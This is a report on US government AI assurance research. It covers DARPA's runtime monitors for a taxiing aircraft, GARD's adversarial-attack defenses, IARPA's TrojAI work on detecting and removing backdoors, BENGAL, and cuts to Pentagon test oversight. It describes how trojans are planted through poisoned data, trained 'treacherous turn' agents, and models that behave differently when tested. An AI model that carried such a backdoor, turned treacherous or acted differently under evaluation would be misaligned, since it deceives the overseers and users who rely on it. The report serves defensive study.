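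The original network met this requirement in only 55 percent of about 4,000 runs, and in 9 percent the aircraft left the runway. It did badly in the early morning, on clear afternoons, and at a place where another runway crossed the first and obscured the markings. The afternoon results were harder to explain because the pictures were bright and sharp. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moved across the image after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the failed cases using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every run succeeded, so the fault was in the network, not the steering controller.

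They then trained new versions on the same number of images, chosen in different ways.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random mix of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the difficult stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining did not always help. Further training on additional pictures of the intersection lowered one network's success rate from 82 to 73 percent. The researchers acknowledged that failing in 14 percent of runs was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was only a prototype. NSF grants helped pay for the work, so even this example of defense-funded assurance depended partly on civilian money.

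Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, built the run-time part for the same kind of taxiing system. Their software uses the network's estimates of position and heading, the camera image, and a check for unusual images. From these it calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each of nine strips across the runway, now and for the next two seconds. The measure of assurance is the total probability for the strips within 2 meters of the centerline. If there is at least a 30 percent chance that the aircraft is farther out, the safety claim no longer holds.

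In one simulated test, researchers ran a network trained in clear weather under an overcast sky. The network's own estimates identified only 1 percent of the cases in which the aircraft was outside the limit, while the assurance software caught 99 percent. But the software also raised a false alarm in 20 percent of the cases in which the aircraft was inside the limit. If the aircraft were outside the limit in 10 of every 1,000 images, the software would catch nearly all 10 but raise about 198 false alarms, so an aircraft that stopped for every alarm would make little progress.

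A team led by Collins Aerospace tried to reduce unnecessary stops. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the team's design, in which separate monitors estimated the aircraft's position from GPS, motion sensors and conventional image processing. The system used whichever estimate was most reliable at the time. It could order the aircraft to stop or only to slow down, which gave the network time to recover. In simulations with networks that were badly trained on purpose, it intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer also cautioned that a monitor is useful only if engineers can verify it more easily than they can verify the network. That may be possible for an aircraft following a line with GPS, but it is harder for a system that has to recognize people.

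The Collins team also wrote its assurance argument in a form that software could check, and exported it to a tool used by Asaadi and colleagues' group at NASA's research park. In the assurance case that Asaadi and colleagues envisaged, the numerical measure would change during a run and the vehicle would respond to it. People would revise the written argument between missions, because its main purpose is to convince people. By 2020, they had built the numerical measure but left using it to update the argument for later.

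The teams also tested some of this outside the simulator. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), a small test aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and went around it, and it stopped when someone obscured the camera or added noise to its images. Other teams tested a military ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle. DARPA did not report success rates for the live aircraft tests, and Neema said the technology needed more work before deployment.

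In later phases, the researchers worked on a harder problem, avoiding other aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reported that by May 2023 they had demonstrated collision avoidance with two Boeing test aircraft. Formal analysis of a Boeing avoidance network had also found an error that ordinary testing could have missed. In some cases the network did not turn the aircraft away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Cofer concluded that engineers could soon justify using small networks with a few simple inputs in critical aviation systems, but not networks that interpret camera images. Assured Autonomy had therefore made the most progress on problems simpler than TaxiNet's.

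### GARD

The Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program dealt with deliberate attacks on AI systems. When it launched the program, DARPA (2019) described a stop sign with small alterations that a person would ignore but that led a car's vision system to read it as a 45-mph speed limit. Most existing defenses worked only against the particular attack they were designed for, and attackers soon found another.

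DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, defined the attacker broadly. An attacker might corrupt the training data or alter the input to a finished system. They might know every detail of the network, only be able to send it inputs and see the outputs, or have no access to it. They might change a digital image or put a sticker on a real object. Defenses had to work on images and on either sound or video. The program also covered backdoors planted through training data, so it overlapped with IARPA's TrojAI. It excluded data theft, ordinary computer security and attacks on actual military systems.

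The best general defense at the time was adversarial training. A network normally learns by adjusting its internal settings, θ, to reduce its average error on examples, each made up of an input x and its correct label y. In adversarial training, the computer first looks for the small change δ that does the most damage to each example, and then trains the network on the altered version. In symbols, it looks for the θ that minimizes the average of

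max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε,

where L measures the error and ε is the size limit. This protects against any method of attack that stays within the limit, which is its great advantage. But it is slow, and the protection applies only to the kind of change that ε measures. If ε limits how much each pixel can change, for example, the training may not help against a sticker that completely changes a few pixels.

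Some theoretical work suggested that attacks on neural networks might be unavoidable, so DARPA wanted a theory explaining why networks are vulnerable and when they can be defended. It also wanted defenses that worked against whole classes of attack and had performance limits researchers could calculate.

The call defined two scores for measuring progress. The first is how much of the accuracy lost to an attack a defense recovers, and the second is how many times as much it recovers as an existing defense. Suppose a network identifies 90 percent of images correctly without an attack, 10 percent under attack, 30 percent under attack with an existing defense, and 70 percent with a new one. The new defense recovers 60 of the 80 percentage points lost, for a first score of 0.75. That is three times the 20 points the existing defense recovers, for a second score of 3. By the end of the program,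 DARPA wanted the first score to exceed 0.95 for images, sound and video, which in this example means identifying more than 86 percent of images correctly under attack.

The second target, for sound and video, was less sensible. DARPA wanted new defenses to recover more than 100 times as much of the accuracy lost to an attack as existing defenses did. No defense can recover more than all of the lost accuracy, so the target was impossible to meet if the existing defense already recovered 1 percent or more.

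GARD's most lasting product is probably its test software. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a platform on which researchers can run the same attacks against different defenses and vary the conditions to see whether the results hold. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending machine learning systems, so researchers can test a new defense against published attacks without programming each one, and others can repeat the test. According to DARPA's *GARD*, researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google contributed to the program's public tools. They also released a dataset for testing defenses against physical patches that fool object detectors, and a set of practice defenses for researchers to examine.

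The hardest test for a defense is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defense works and designs the attack to get around it. The call relied entirely on published attacks and barred the defense teams from developing new ones, so a new defense could do well against every attack in the library and still fail against someone who had studied it. Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and their colleagues showed that this risk was real in 2020, when they broke 13 published defenses whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

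DARPA's summary of GARD lists tools and data but no scores against the program's targets. Matt Turek, then deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for GARD, said in 2024 that the program had built state-of-the-art defenses. But the best defenses, from GARD or anyone else, were still far from reliable. On RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, the top networks in 2024 misclassified about a quarter of the images in a standard set of small pictures when under strong attack. GARD did make it easier to tell whether a defense worked.

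### What came next

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023 to test whether AI could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. For the final, organizers planted flaws in widely used programs, and seven teams' automated systems searched for them. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. Each task cost about $152 on average. The challenge is weak evidence about the reliability of AI itself because it used AI to check other software. It is better evidence of political continuity, since DARPA launched it under Biden and awarded the final prizes under Trump in August 2025.

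Researchers in DARPA's AI Quantified program are looking for mathematical ways to predict, with guarantees, what a model can do beyond the problems on which they have tested it. Ordinary benchmarks don't provide this. A model that answers 90 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly may do much worse on slightly different questions, and the score doesn't show how much worse. The program's aim is more ambitious than building better benchmarks, and it may be achievable only for narrow classes of problems. HigherGov, a commercial database of government spending, summarizes DARPA's June 2025 budget documents on a page titled *Information & Communications Technology*, which lists work on measuring generative AI but gives no results.

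DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) opened a program to build a team of specialists who attack the military's AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team is meant to combine attacks on the AI with physical methods, hacking and electronic warfare, as a real enemy might. SABER continues GARD's subject, but GARD was basic research that excluded military systems and data, and its results were suitable for publication. SABER tests battlefield systems, whose weaknesses the Pentagon has good reason to keep secret.

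CLARA is the newest of these programs. It tries to combine machine learning, which can handle messy data but is hard to explain, with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit rules and can show each step. In a medical system, for example, a neural network might estimate from a scan how likely a disease is, and a reasoning program could then apply rules about drug interactions to choose a treatment. A doctor could check every step after the estimate. But if the network had misread the scan, the treatment could be wrong even though the reasoning was valid. CLARA's researchers therefore have to combine the two methods in ways that keep the whole system accurate as well as explainable.

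Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports that some teams will develop theory, algorithms and open-source software, while others will build a library that lets the different systems work together. In the 15-month first phase, teams will compare their systems with the best existing ones. An optional 9-month second phase will extend the approach to more kinds of AI. DARPA aimed to make the awards within 120 days of announcing the program, so the first phase should run well into 2027, and it is too early to judge the results.

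Under Biden, DARPA had already called for systems that combine learning with symbolic reasoning, the idea behind CLARA, in its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning program. Collins Aerospace joined that program after its work on Assured Autonomy. However, CLARA is a smaller commitment per team than GARD was, with at most $2 million for each project over two years. GARD was a four-year program, and Intel (2020) described the award it shared with Georgia Tech as a "multimillion-dollar" effort.

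### Did anyone use the results?

DARPA tries to pass technology to others when a program ends, and it did so with GARD. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that some of GARD's tools went to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, now the Super Intelligence Office, which could adapt them for the rest of the military. Turek did not name any system in service that used them. Delivering tools is only an early step toward adoption, so the transfer is not evidence that military AI systems now have GARD's defenses.

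Adoption outside the military is easier to see. A nonprofit foundation now looks after seL4. IBM had released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox before GARD began, so the toolbox's survival did not depend on DARPA alone. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, researchers can find that program's tools through a public portal. Engineers were still using the taxiing problem to develop assurance methods after the program's planned end. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), for example, uses the case of an aircraft following a wet runway at dusk. Cofer's team also worked with Europe's aviation regulator on using formal verification to certify machine learning, and an international committee was drafting a standard covering many of the same problems.

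This pattern is common for early-stage research. DARPA paid to develop methods and train people, and universities, companies and standards bodies then continued some of the work. But nobody has to maintain the software after a program's last payment, and a later DARPA program may start again with different teams. A particular tool or research group can therefore be lost even if funding for assurance continues.

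### The money and the missing budget line

DARPA's public totals for AI include much more than assurance. Its AI Next campaign, which began in 2018 during Trump's first term, spent more than $2 billion on AI for national security. The Biden administration continued the campaign, and in 2022 DARPA's director told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the campaign's key areas included making AI more robust and reliable. DARPA requested $412 million for AI for fiscal year 2023, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster critical defense technologies* (2022). In 2024 the administration requested $310 million for AI Forward, a newer initiative on trustworthy AI.

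Individual assurance programs are much smaller. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024, its last year, and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending. DARPA was already preparing to launch SABER, so the drop in GARD's budget request did not mean the agency had lost interest in adversarial attacks.

Congress has sometimes added money. For fiscal year 2019, it provided an extra $25 million for DARPA's AI research, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), and DARPA planned new AI programs for the following year.

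The most useful public series for a longer comparison was DARPA's "Information & Communications Technology" budget line, which paid for applied research on AI, computing and cybersecurity. The table below shows the line's average for the fiscal years that began under each president, based on HigherGov's figures and not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal years | President when they began | Yearly average, in millions of dollars |
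|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | Obama | 340 |
| 2018–2021 | Trump | 401 |
| 2022–2025 | Biden | 378 |

The budget line did not collapse after either change of party in the White House, though inflation left average funding under Biden worth less than under Obama. Its largest drop, almost a third between 2022 and 2024, came in the middle of Biden's presidency. These figures give only a rough idea of assurance funding because the line also paid for quantum computing, network defense and forecasts of mineral markets, and other lines probably paid for some assurance work.

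The series stops at 2025 because DARPA replaced this and other applied research lines the following year. The agency moved many of the projects to new lines rather than ending the research. For fiscal year 2026, it also requested nothing for its old basic research line, "Defense Research Sciences", and, according to HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, requested $360.5 million for a new one. Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) found that another $1.4 billion was for projects previously in a line on network-centric warfare.

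The new budget line that most clearly includes AI is "Advanced Enabling Technologies", with a request of $345.6 million. This figure is not comparable to the $365 million that Congress provided for the old information and communications line in 2025, because the new line also covers electronics, quantum science and photonics and pays for a later stage of research, according to HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies*. The office responsible for much of the work has also changed. The Information Innovation Office was inviting proposals in November 2025, but by June 2026 DARPA was using the name Information Processing Techniques Office for its office-wide call. To learn whether spending on assurance rose or fell after 2025, an analyst would have to trace each program through the detailed budget documents and add up the amounts.

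## What did IARPA's TrojAI program achieve over seven years?

TrojAI's researchers learned to detect AI models sabotaged with trojans when the models were fairly small and the researchers had similar ones to study first. They did not find a reliable way to do this for large language models, or to remove a trojan completely once they knew it was there. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls large language models a "security crisis".

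IARPA presented the program to possible bidders in February 2019 and research began in 2020, both during Trump's first term. In 2022, under Biden, IARPA added a second phase that covered more kinds of AI and the removal of trojans. The final report is dated January 23, 2026, a year into Trump's second term. The program therefore touched three presidential terms, but the research seems to have fallen almost entirely within the first two. The last test rounds date from December 2024, and Reese and colleagues describe a model released in January 2025 as coming after the program ended. TrojAI is good evidence that an intelligence program can survive one change of party and even expand after it, but weak evidence about the change in 2025, when little was left to cancel except publication. Outsiders also can't check whether its classified budget held steady.

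### How a trojan gets into a model

Suppose a company is training a network to read road signs, and a saboteur can alter some of the training pictures. The saboteur adds a small yellow square to a few hundred pictures of stop signs and changes their labels to "speed limit 45". Most of the stop signs in the training set are unaltered, so the network still learns to read ordinary stop signs correctly, but it also learns to read a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. The buyer finds nothing wrong when testing the network on ordinary pictures, yet anyone who puts a yellow sticker on a stop sign can make a car that uses the network drive through the junction.

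The altered stop sign that DARPA used to introduce GARD exploited a weakness the network already had. An attacker who plants a trojan can instead choose a trigger that is easy to use and that testers are unlikely to try.

Attackers have an opportunity because few organizations build a model entirely by themselves. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), the best models are so expensive to train that people often buy them ready-made, and even those who train their own usually take some data from elsewhere. An attacker may need to alter only a little of that data. In an experiment cited by Reese and colleagues, poisoning 0.1 percent of a language model's initial training data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive later safety training. The threat is still current. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), describes how poisoned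 data and models can turn coding agents against their users.

IARPA therefore assumed that the buyer had the finished model but no access to the data used to train it. A detector would have to examine the model alone and estimate how likely it was to contain a trojan.

### Separate teams to build the tests

As lead contractors, Arm, SRI International, the security company Peraton and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley developed detectors with help from university researchers. Johns Hopkins APL and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute worked on the tests with NIST and Sandia, and no contractor graded its own work.

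For each round, the testers trained a new collection of models, poisoned about half of them, and usually divided the collection into three sets. They published the first set, with labels showing which models were poisoned, so that teams could develop their detectors. The second stayed on NIST's computers for the official test. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could gradually fit a detector to that test by watching their scores. The testers kept the third set hidden to check for this.

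Teams sent their detectors to NIST as self-contained programs. NIST ran them on a virtual machine with no internet connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard, where outside researchers could also compete. The teams never saw the test models, so they could not inspect a suspicious one by hand and adjust the answer. This was stricter than the testing in much academic research, where the people who invent a defense also choose the attacks they test it against.

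However, the arrangement was politically vulnerable because deep enough cuts to NIST's AI staff would have left TrojAI without its test machines, even if IARPA's own budget had stayed intact.

Building fair tests was hard. A badly trained network that often misreads stop signs looks much like a poisoned one, so the testers had to make every model accurate and reasonably resistant to ordinary attacks. They also put trigger stickers on the wrong kinds of sign and kept the correct labels, which forced the network to learn the intended combination of sign and sticker when it might otherwise have learned to recognize only the sticker. Even so, false alarms remained a major problem throughout the program.

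### From road signs to language models

In the first round in June 2020, the models classified road signs that the testers had placed against street scenes, and the triggers were colored polygons. Later triggers worked only in a certain position or color, and some were filters that tinted the whole picture. The testers then moved to other kinds of AI, as this selection of rounds shows.

| Round | What the models did | Models built | Released as examples |
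|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| March 2021 | Judged whether text was positive or negative | 2,664 | 1,656 |
| September 2021 | Answered questions about a text | 840 | 120 |
| December 2022 | Detected malicious PDF files | 360 | 120 |
| February 2023 | Located objects in images | 486 | 121 |
| July 2023 | Navigated a simple grid | 714 | 238 |
| April 2024 | Generated text (large language models) | 24 | 12 |
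| October 2024 | Followed instructions (large language models) | 147 | 11 |

The testers reduced the number of examples because a real buyer is unlikely to have a thousand models of the right kind, each labeled as sabotaged or not.

In the first round with large language models, detectors could find a trigger by letting the poisoned model complete it, which the testers had not intended. One trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer", had appeared so often in training that the model produced the rest of the phrase when given only "mercury". For later models, the testers chose a subtler effect. When the trigger appeared, the model answered the user's question correctly and then went on to advertise a made-up product. It generated a new advertisement to suit each question, so a detector could not look for one fixed wrong answer.

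In the grid rounds, an agent learned by trial and error to reach a green square without stepping in lava. The testers rewarded poisoned agents for stepping into lava after seeing a trigger, which in one round was a cross-shaped pattern of lava squares that could occur naturally. They also studied what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. The testers could easily train an agent to do this, but none learned to do it unprompted in the simple environments they tried. That none did is only weak evidence about more capable systems, which may understand that they have overseers.

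### Looking for traces in the weights

A trojan has to be stored in a network's weights, the internal settings that training adjusts. Weight analysis means searching those weights for statistical signs of the trojan.

ICSI's detector computed simple statistics for each layer of every example model, such as the smallest, largest and average weight. Sometimes it also computed singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. A standard machine-learning classifier then learned which combinations of these numbers were typical of poisoned models. Given a new model, the detector computed the same numbers and returned the probability of a trojan. It was usually fast because it never had to run the model. Another advantage is that the statistics are the same for two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons and so behave identically.

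The program first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answered "50 percent" would score about 0.69. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities and avoiding extreme answers, so IARPA eventually made the area under the curve (AUC) the main measure of success. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. ICSI reported both measures for seven rounds.

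| Round | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 12: malware detection (PDF files) | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13: object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14: grid navigation | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15: natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16: grid navigation, random lava | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17: malware detection (Android apps) | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18: malware detection (network traffic) | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The malware rounds show that a good score in one setting doesn't guarantee a good score in another. The detector was almost perfect on small neural networks that took lists of file features as input. On larger ones that took raw network traffic, it ranked models only moderately well, and its probabilities were worse than a constant guess of 50 percent.

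Even the high scores depended on having examples from the same round. Reese and colleagues report that methods developed for images often failed on language and took substantial work to adapt. ICSI also found that accuracy fell as models grew, probably because a large model can hold a trojan in many tiny changes, none of which stands out. But larger models also gave the classifier more statistics to learn from, which requires more examples, so model size may not explain the whole decline.

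A high AUC also would not necessarily make a detector useful to an agency that buys models. If a detector caught 95 percent of poisoned models and wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean ones, 95 of every 100 alarms would be correct among TrojAI's models, about half of which were poisoned. If only one in 1,000 purchased models were poisoned, fewer than 2 of every 100 alarms would be correct.

### Searching for the trigger

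Trigger inversion starts from what a trojan does. If a yellow square turns stop signs into speed limit signs, then some small change to the picture must have an unusually large effect, and a computer can look for it. In Neural Cleanse, an influential early version, the computer takes a set of clean images and a suspected target label t. It then looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. An image x becomes

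x′ = (1 − m)x + mp,

and the computer adjusts m and p to minimize the average of

L(x′, t) + λ|m|.

Here L is small when the network gives the altered image the label t, |m| is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large masks. The computer repeats the search for every label. Getting a clean network to label any sign a speed limit sign might require repainting a third of the picture. If changing a few pixels is enough for one label, and every other label needs far more, that one label is probably the target of a trojan.

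This method takes much more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. It does not need hundreds of labeled examples, and it did better than weight analysis on models that the testers had trained from scratch.

The testers' more elaborate triggers violated the search method's assumptions. A search that favors small masks tends to miss a filter that tints the whole picture. If a trigger affects only one kind of sign, the computer may have to test each pair of original and target labels separately, which means 380 searches for 20 kinds of sign.

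Triggers are even harder to find in text than in images. A computer can calculate which small change to a pixel brings the image closer to the target label, but a word cannot be changed slightly, and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word phrases. Keltin Grimes, a member of the Software Engineering Institute's testing team, and his colleagues also built trojans that responded to a subject, such as computer science, however the user worded the request. Reese and colleagues conclude that such attacks, together with the number of possible inputs, make the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

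### Flaws that nobody planted

Some detectors found triggers in models that the testers had not poisoned. Networks often learn shortcuts. For example, one trained mostly on pictures of cows in fields may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can use it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural trojans".

They make it harder to interpret an alarm. A detector may correctly find that a small change controls the model's output, but this does not show that anyone sabotaged the model. An intelligence agency checking whether a supplier is hostile may therefore get a false alarm. An engineer who only wants the model to work has still found a real fault. Reese and colleagues say that some of TrojAI's methods can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws, so the program's value for AI assurance extends beyond deliberate attacks.

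### Removing a trojan

A large model is expensive to replace, so in its last year the program also tested ways to repair one. A good repair disables the trojan and leaves the model's other abilities alone. The testers combined the two aims in a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀.

A₀ and A₁ are the attack's success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's scores on ordinary tasks. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 90 to 45 percent and the model's score on ordinary tasks from 60 to 57 percent, the repair's fidelity is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. A repair that stopped the attack completely without changing the model's score would have a fidelity of 1.

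On the leaderboard for language models in late December 2024, the best of seven entries scored 0.52. The example program that NIST provided to show teams how to package their software scored 0.45, ahead of four of the other six. Two entries damaged the models so badly that the models got only about a quarter of the answers right on a four-choice general knowledge test, no better than guessing. The least damaged models got 59 percent.

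Repair can also worsen a model that never had a trojan. Because a repair may remove only part of a trojan, the owner cannot be certain that the model is safe afterward. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved scientific problem.

Given these limits, they advise organizations not to rely only on inspecting the finished model, which was TrojAI's main focus. They recommend having a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use, and using several layers of protection, including checks on where data and models came from, filters on inputs and monitoring after deployment.

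### What the long run paid for

The clearest benefit of TrojAI's length was that the program could follow changes in AI. IARPA presented it in the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs but was very small by today's standards. TrojAI could not begin serious work on large language models until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023. Without the 2022 extension, the program might have ended with good results on image classifiers but few on the systems that agencies now want to use. The largest models it tested still had only 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of the time.

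The testers also had time to correct their own mistakes, such as the language models that recited their triggers. Their 19,264 test models are probably the program's most durable product, because training thousands of models with known trojans is tedious and expensive, and few university groups would do it themselves. Another 28,235 models were left over. *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) released leftover models in May 2025, warning that some might be poorly trained.

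TrojAI's role in creating a research community is harder to judge. In AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, the program manager said TrojAI was already influencing related science before it ended. The contractors published many papers, and Reese and colleagues say the datasets have become a standard in the field, but that they had hoped for more outside participation. Research on trojans grew quickly everywhere in these years, and some of it would have happened without IARPA.

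The leaderboard also cannot show how much detectors improved between 2020 and 2024. The tasks changed, the triggers became harder to detect and the number of examples fell, so a score of 0.75 in a later round could represent better research than 0.95 in an earlier one. To measure progress, the testers would also have had to run new detectors on the old rounds under the original conditions.

### BENGAL and what followed

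IARPA's closest thing to a successor to TrojAI is BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations), a program that deals with flaws in large language models. It is much shorter than TrojAI, with a planned length of two years. In its call for proposals, *BENGAL BAA* (2023), IARPA asked for software that would work like a virus scanner for language models.

BENGAL survived the change of administration in 2025, but its content did not stay the same. IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023) listed four topics:

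- bias, and ways to make a model offer different analytical perspectives
- hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements
- leaks of sensitive information
- unreliable or poisoned sources

In 2024, IARPA's then director, Rick Muller, still described bias as a subject of the program (Hansen, *IARPA Advances BENGAL Program*, 2024). The current description, IARPA's *BENGAL*, lists only the last three topics, although "bias" is still in the program's name. IARPA gives no reason for the change. It would fit the new administration's priorities, but it may also be that none of the winning teams proposed to work on bias.

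IARPA first planned to start BENGAL in 2024, and Hansen reported that it had begun that year, but IARPA now gives 2026 as the start. It lists five research teams, at Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. Los Alamos National Laboratory is the independent tester, so IARPA has kept researchers and testers separate. But BENGAL's work on poisoning focuses more on the documents a model reads than on trojans hidden in its weights.

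IARPA's newer programs have a different emphasis. *ETA Proposers Day (ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIPHER, LOCUS, MOVES)* (IARPA, 2025) described them to bidders as "lean, agile programs" that would deliver capabilities for direct intelligence needs. When IARPA (2026) opened these five AI programs to proposals in April, it said they would extract information from sources such as satellite imagery, circuit designs and online video, but did not describe any of them as AI assurance. The agency linked the programs to "ODNI 2.0", a reorganization that has also cut staff at its parent office.

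Trojan detection appears in the IARPA Solutions Marketplace, which opened in August 2026. IARPA (2026) invited companies and universities to offer ways to detect poisoned data, protect models from tampering and contain AI systems, among many other technologies. Intelligence agencies can use the marketplace to pay for research as well as finished products, so a TrojAI team could find new funding there. But a panel assesses each offer from a five-minute video, a form and five slides, normally within a month. An agency can then negotiate a contract without further competition, and it would be up to that agency to ask whether the detector works on models its makers have never seen.

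## Is the independent testing of military AI protected?

TrojAI's contractors could not grade their own detectors, and soldiers need a similar check on the AI systems they receive. At the Pentagon, the main check comes from DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 and gave it duties that no defense secretary can repeal. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo that cut its authorized civilian posts by two thirds. The law has protected the office's existence much better than its capacity. It also does little to protect the testing of AI systems in particular, because many of them can fall outside the office's legal duties.

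### Why learning systems are hard to test

A team testing a conventional missile can fire it at the limits of its specified range and temperature, and use physics to predict what happens in between. Engineers have no comparable theory for a large neural network. A network may work in fog and at dusk but fail when the two are combined. The number of such combinations is practically unlimited, so testers can only try a sample.

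The sample must be large to show that failures are rare. If a system fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Without a monitor, the taxiing aircraft in the earlier example steered dangerously once in 250 runs. A team that tried 50 runs would have an 82 percent chance of seeing no dangerous steering. The monitor was supposed to reduce the rate to once in 5,000. To show that with 95 percent confidence, the team would need about 15,000 runs with no dangerous steering, under conditions like those in which the aircraft will operate.

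The result would then apply only to the version the team tested. Developers often retrain a model after it enters service, and retraining can make it worse, as happened with one of the TaxiNet networks. Testers can reuse their old evidence only if they know what an update changed, which is hard to determine for a neural network.

A system may also behave differently during a test, as a model with a trojan usually does. A language model may detect signs that a scenario is artificial and act more cautiously than it would in real use. Operators, too, may check a targeting aid's suggestions more carefully when they know evaluators are watching than they would when tired in combat.

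Someone has to decide which conditions to test, how many runs are enough, and which updates need a new test. The official buying the system has usually promised a delivery date, and the manufacturer wants to be paid, so both have reasons to prefer an easy test. The military services' own operational test organizations run most of the tests. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the plans for the largest programs and reports the results.

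The law defines the "largest" programs by cost. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reports that DOT&E must oversee programs that cost more than $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, or more than $3 billion to buy. An AI model that helps officers choose targets could cost far less and still affect who is killed. DOT&E can add smaller programs to its oversight list, but it needs enough people to examine them.

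### The cuts of May 2025

In his May 27 memo, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate any "non-statutory or redundant functions". Breaking Defense's *Hegseth reshaping Pentagon’s weapons testing oversight office, cutting staff positions* reported that he limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and ended all its contractor support within seven days. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary.

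The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined the results. The table gives the authorized civilian posts reported in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), with totals added.

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
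| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Half of the authorized posts remained in January 2026, but the recovery was uneven. Cyber assessment had regained nearly all its posts, while land warfare still had only about a quarter. None of these units is specifically for AI. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, the office eliminated a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which was a natural place for AI expertise. (Defense News gives the original number of authorized civilian posts as 126, which does not match GAO's table.)

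DOT&E's oversight list also shrank. It had between 237 and 266 programs in each fiscal year from 2021 through 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because GAO found that DOT&E removed some programs after their testing was complete or the Pentagon had canceled or merged them. DOT&E removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. The list does not show which of the 92 removed programs used AI.

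Even with the shorter list, each remaining employee probably has more to do. DOT&E had about three programs for every authorized civilian post before the cuts and nearly four afterward. It would have had almost six if it had kept all 265 programs. This measure is rough because the posts include administrative staff and some programs need much more attention than others.

The office's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had been given more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Defense News reported particular gaps in electronic warfare. A ship specialist may be able to review an aircraft's test plan, but is less likely to notice that the aircraft's AI was never tested against jamming.

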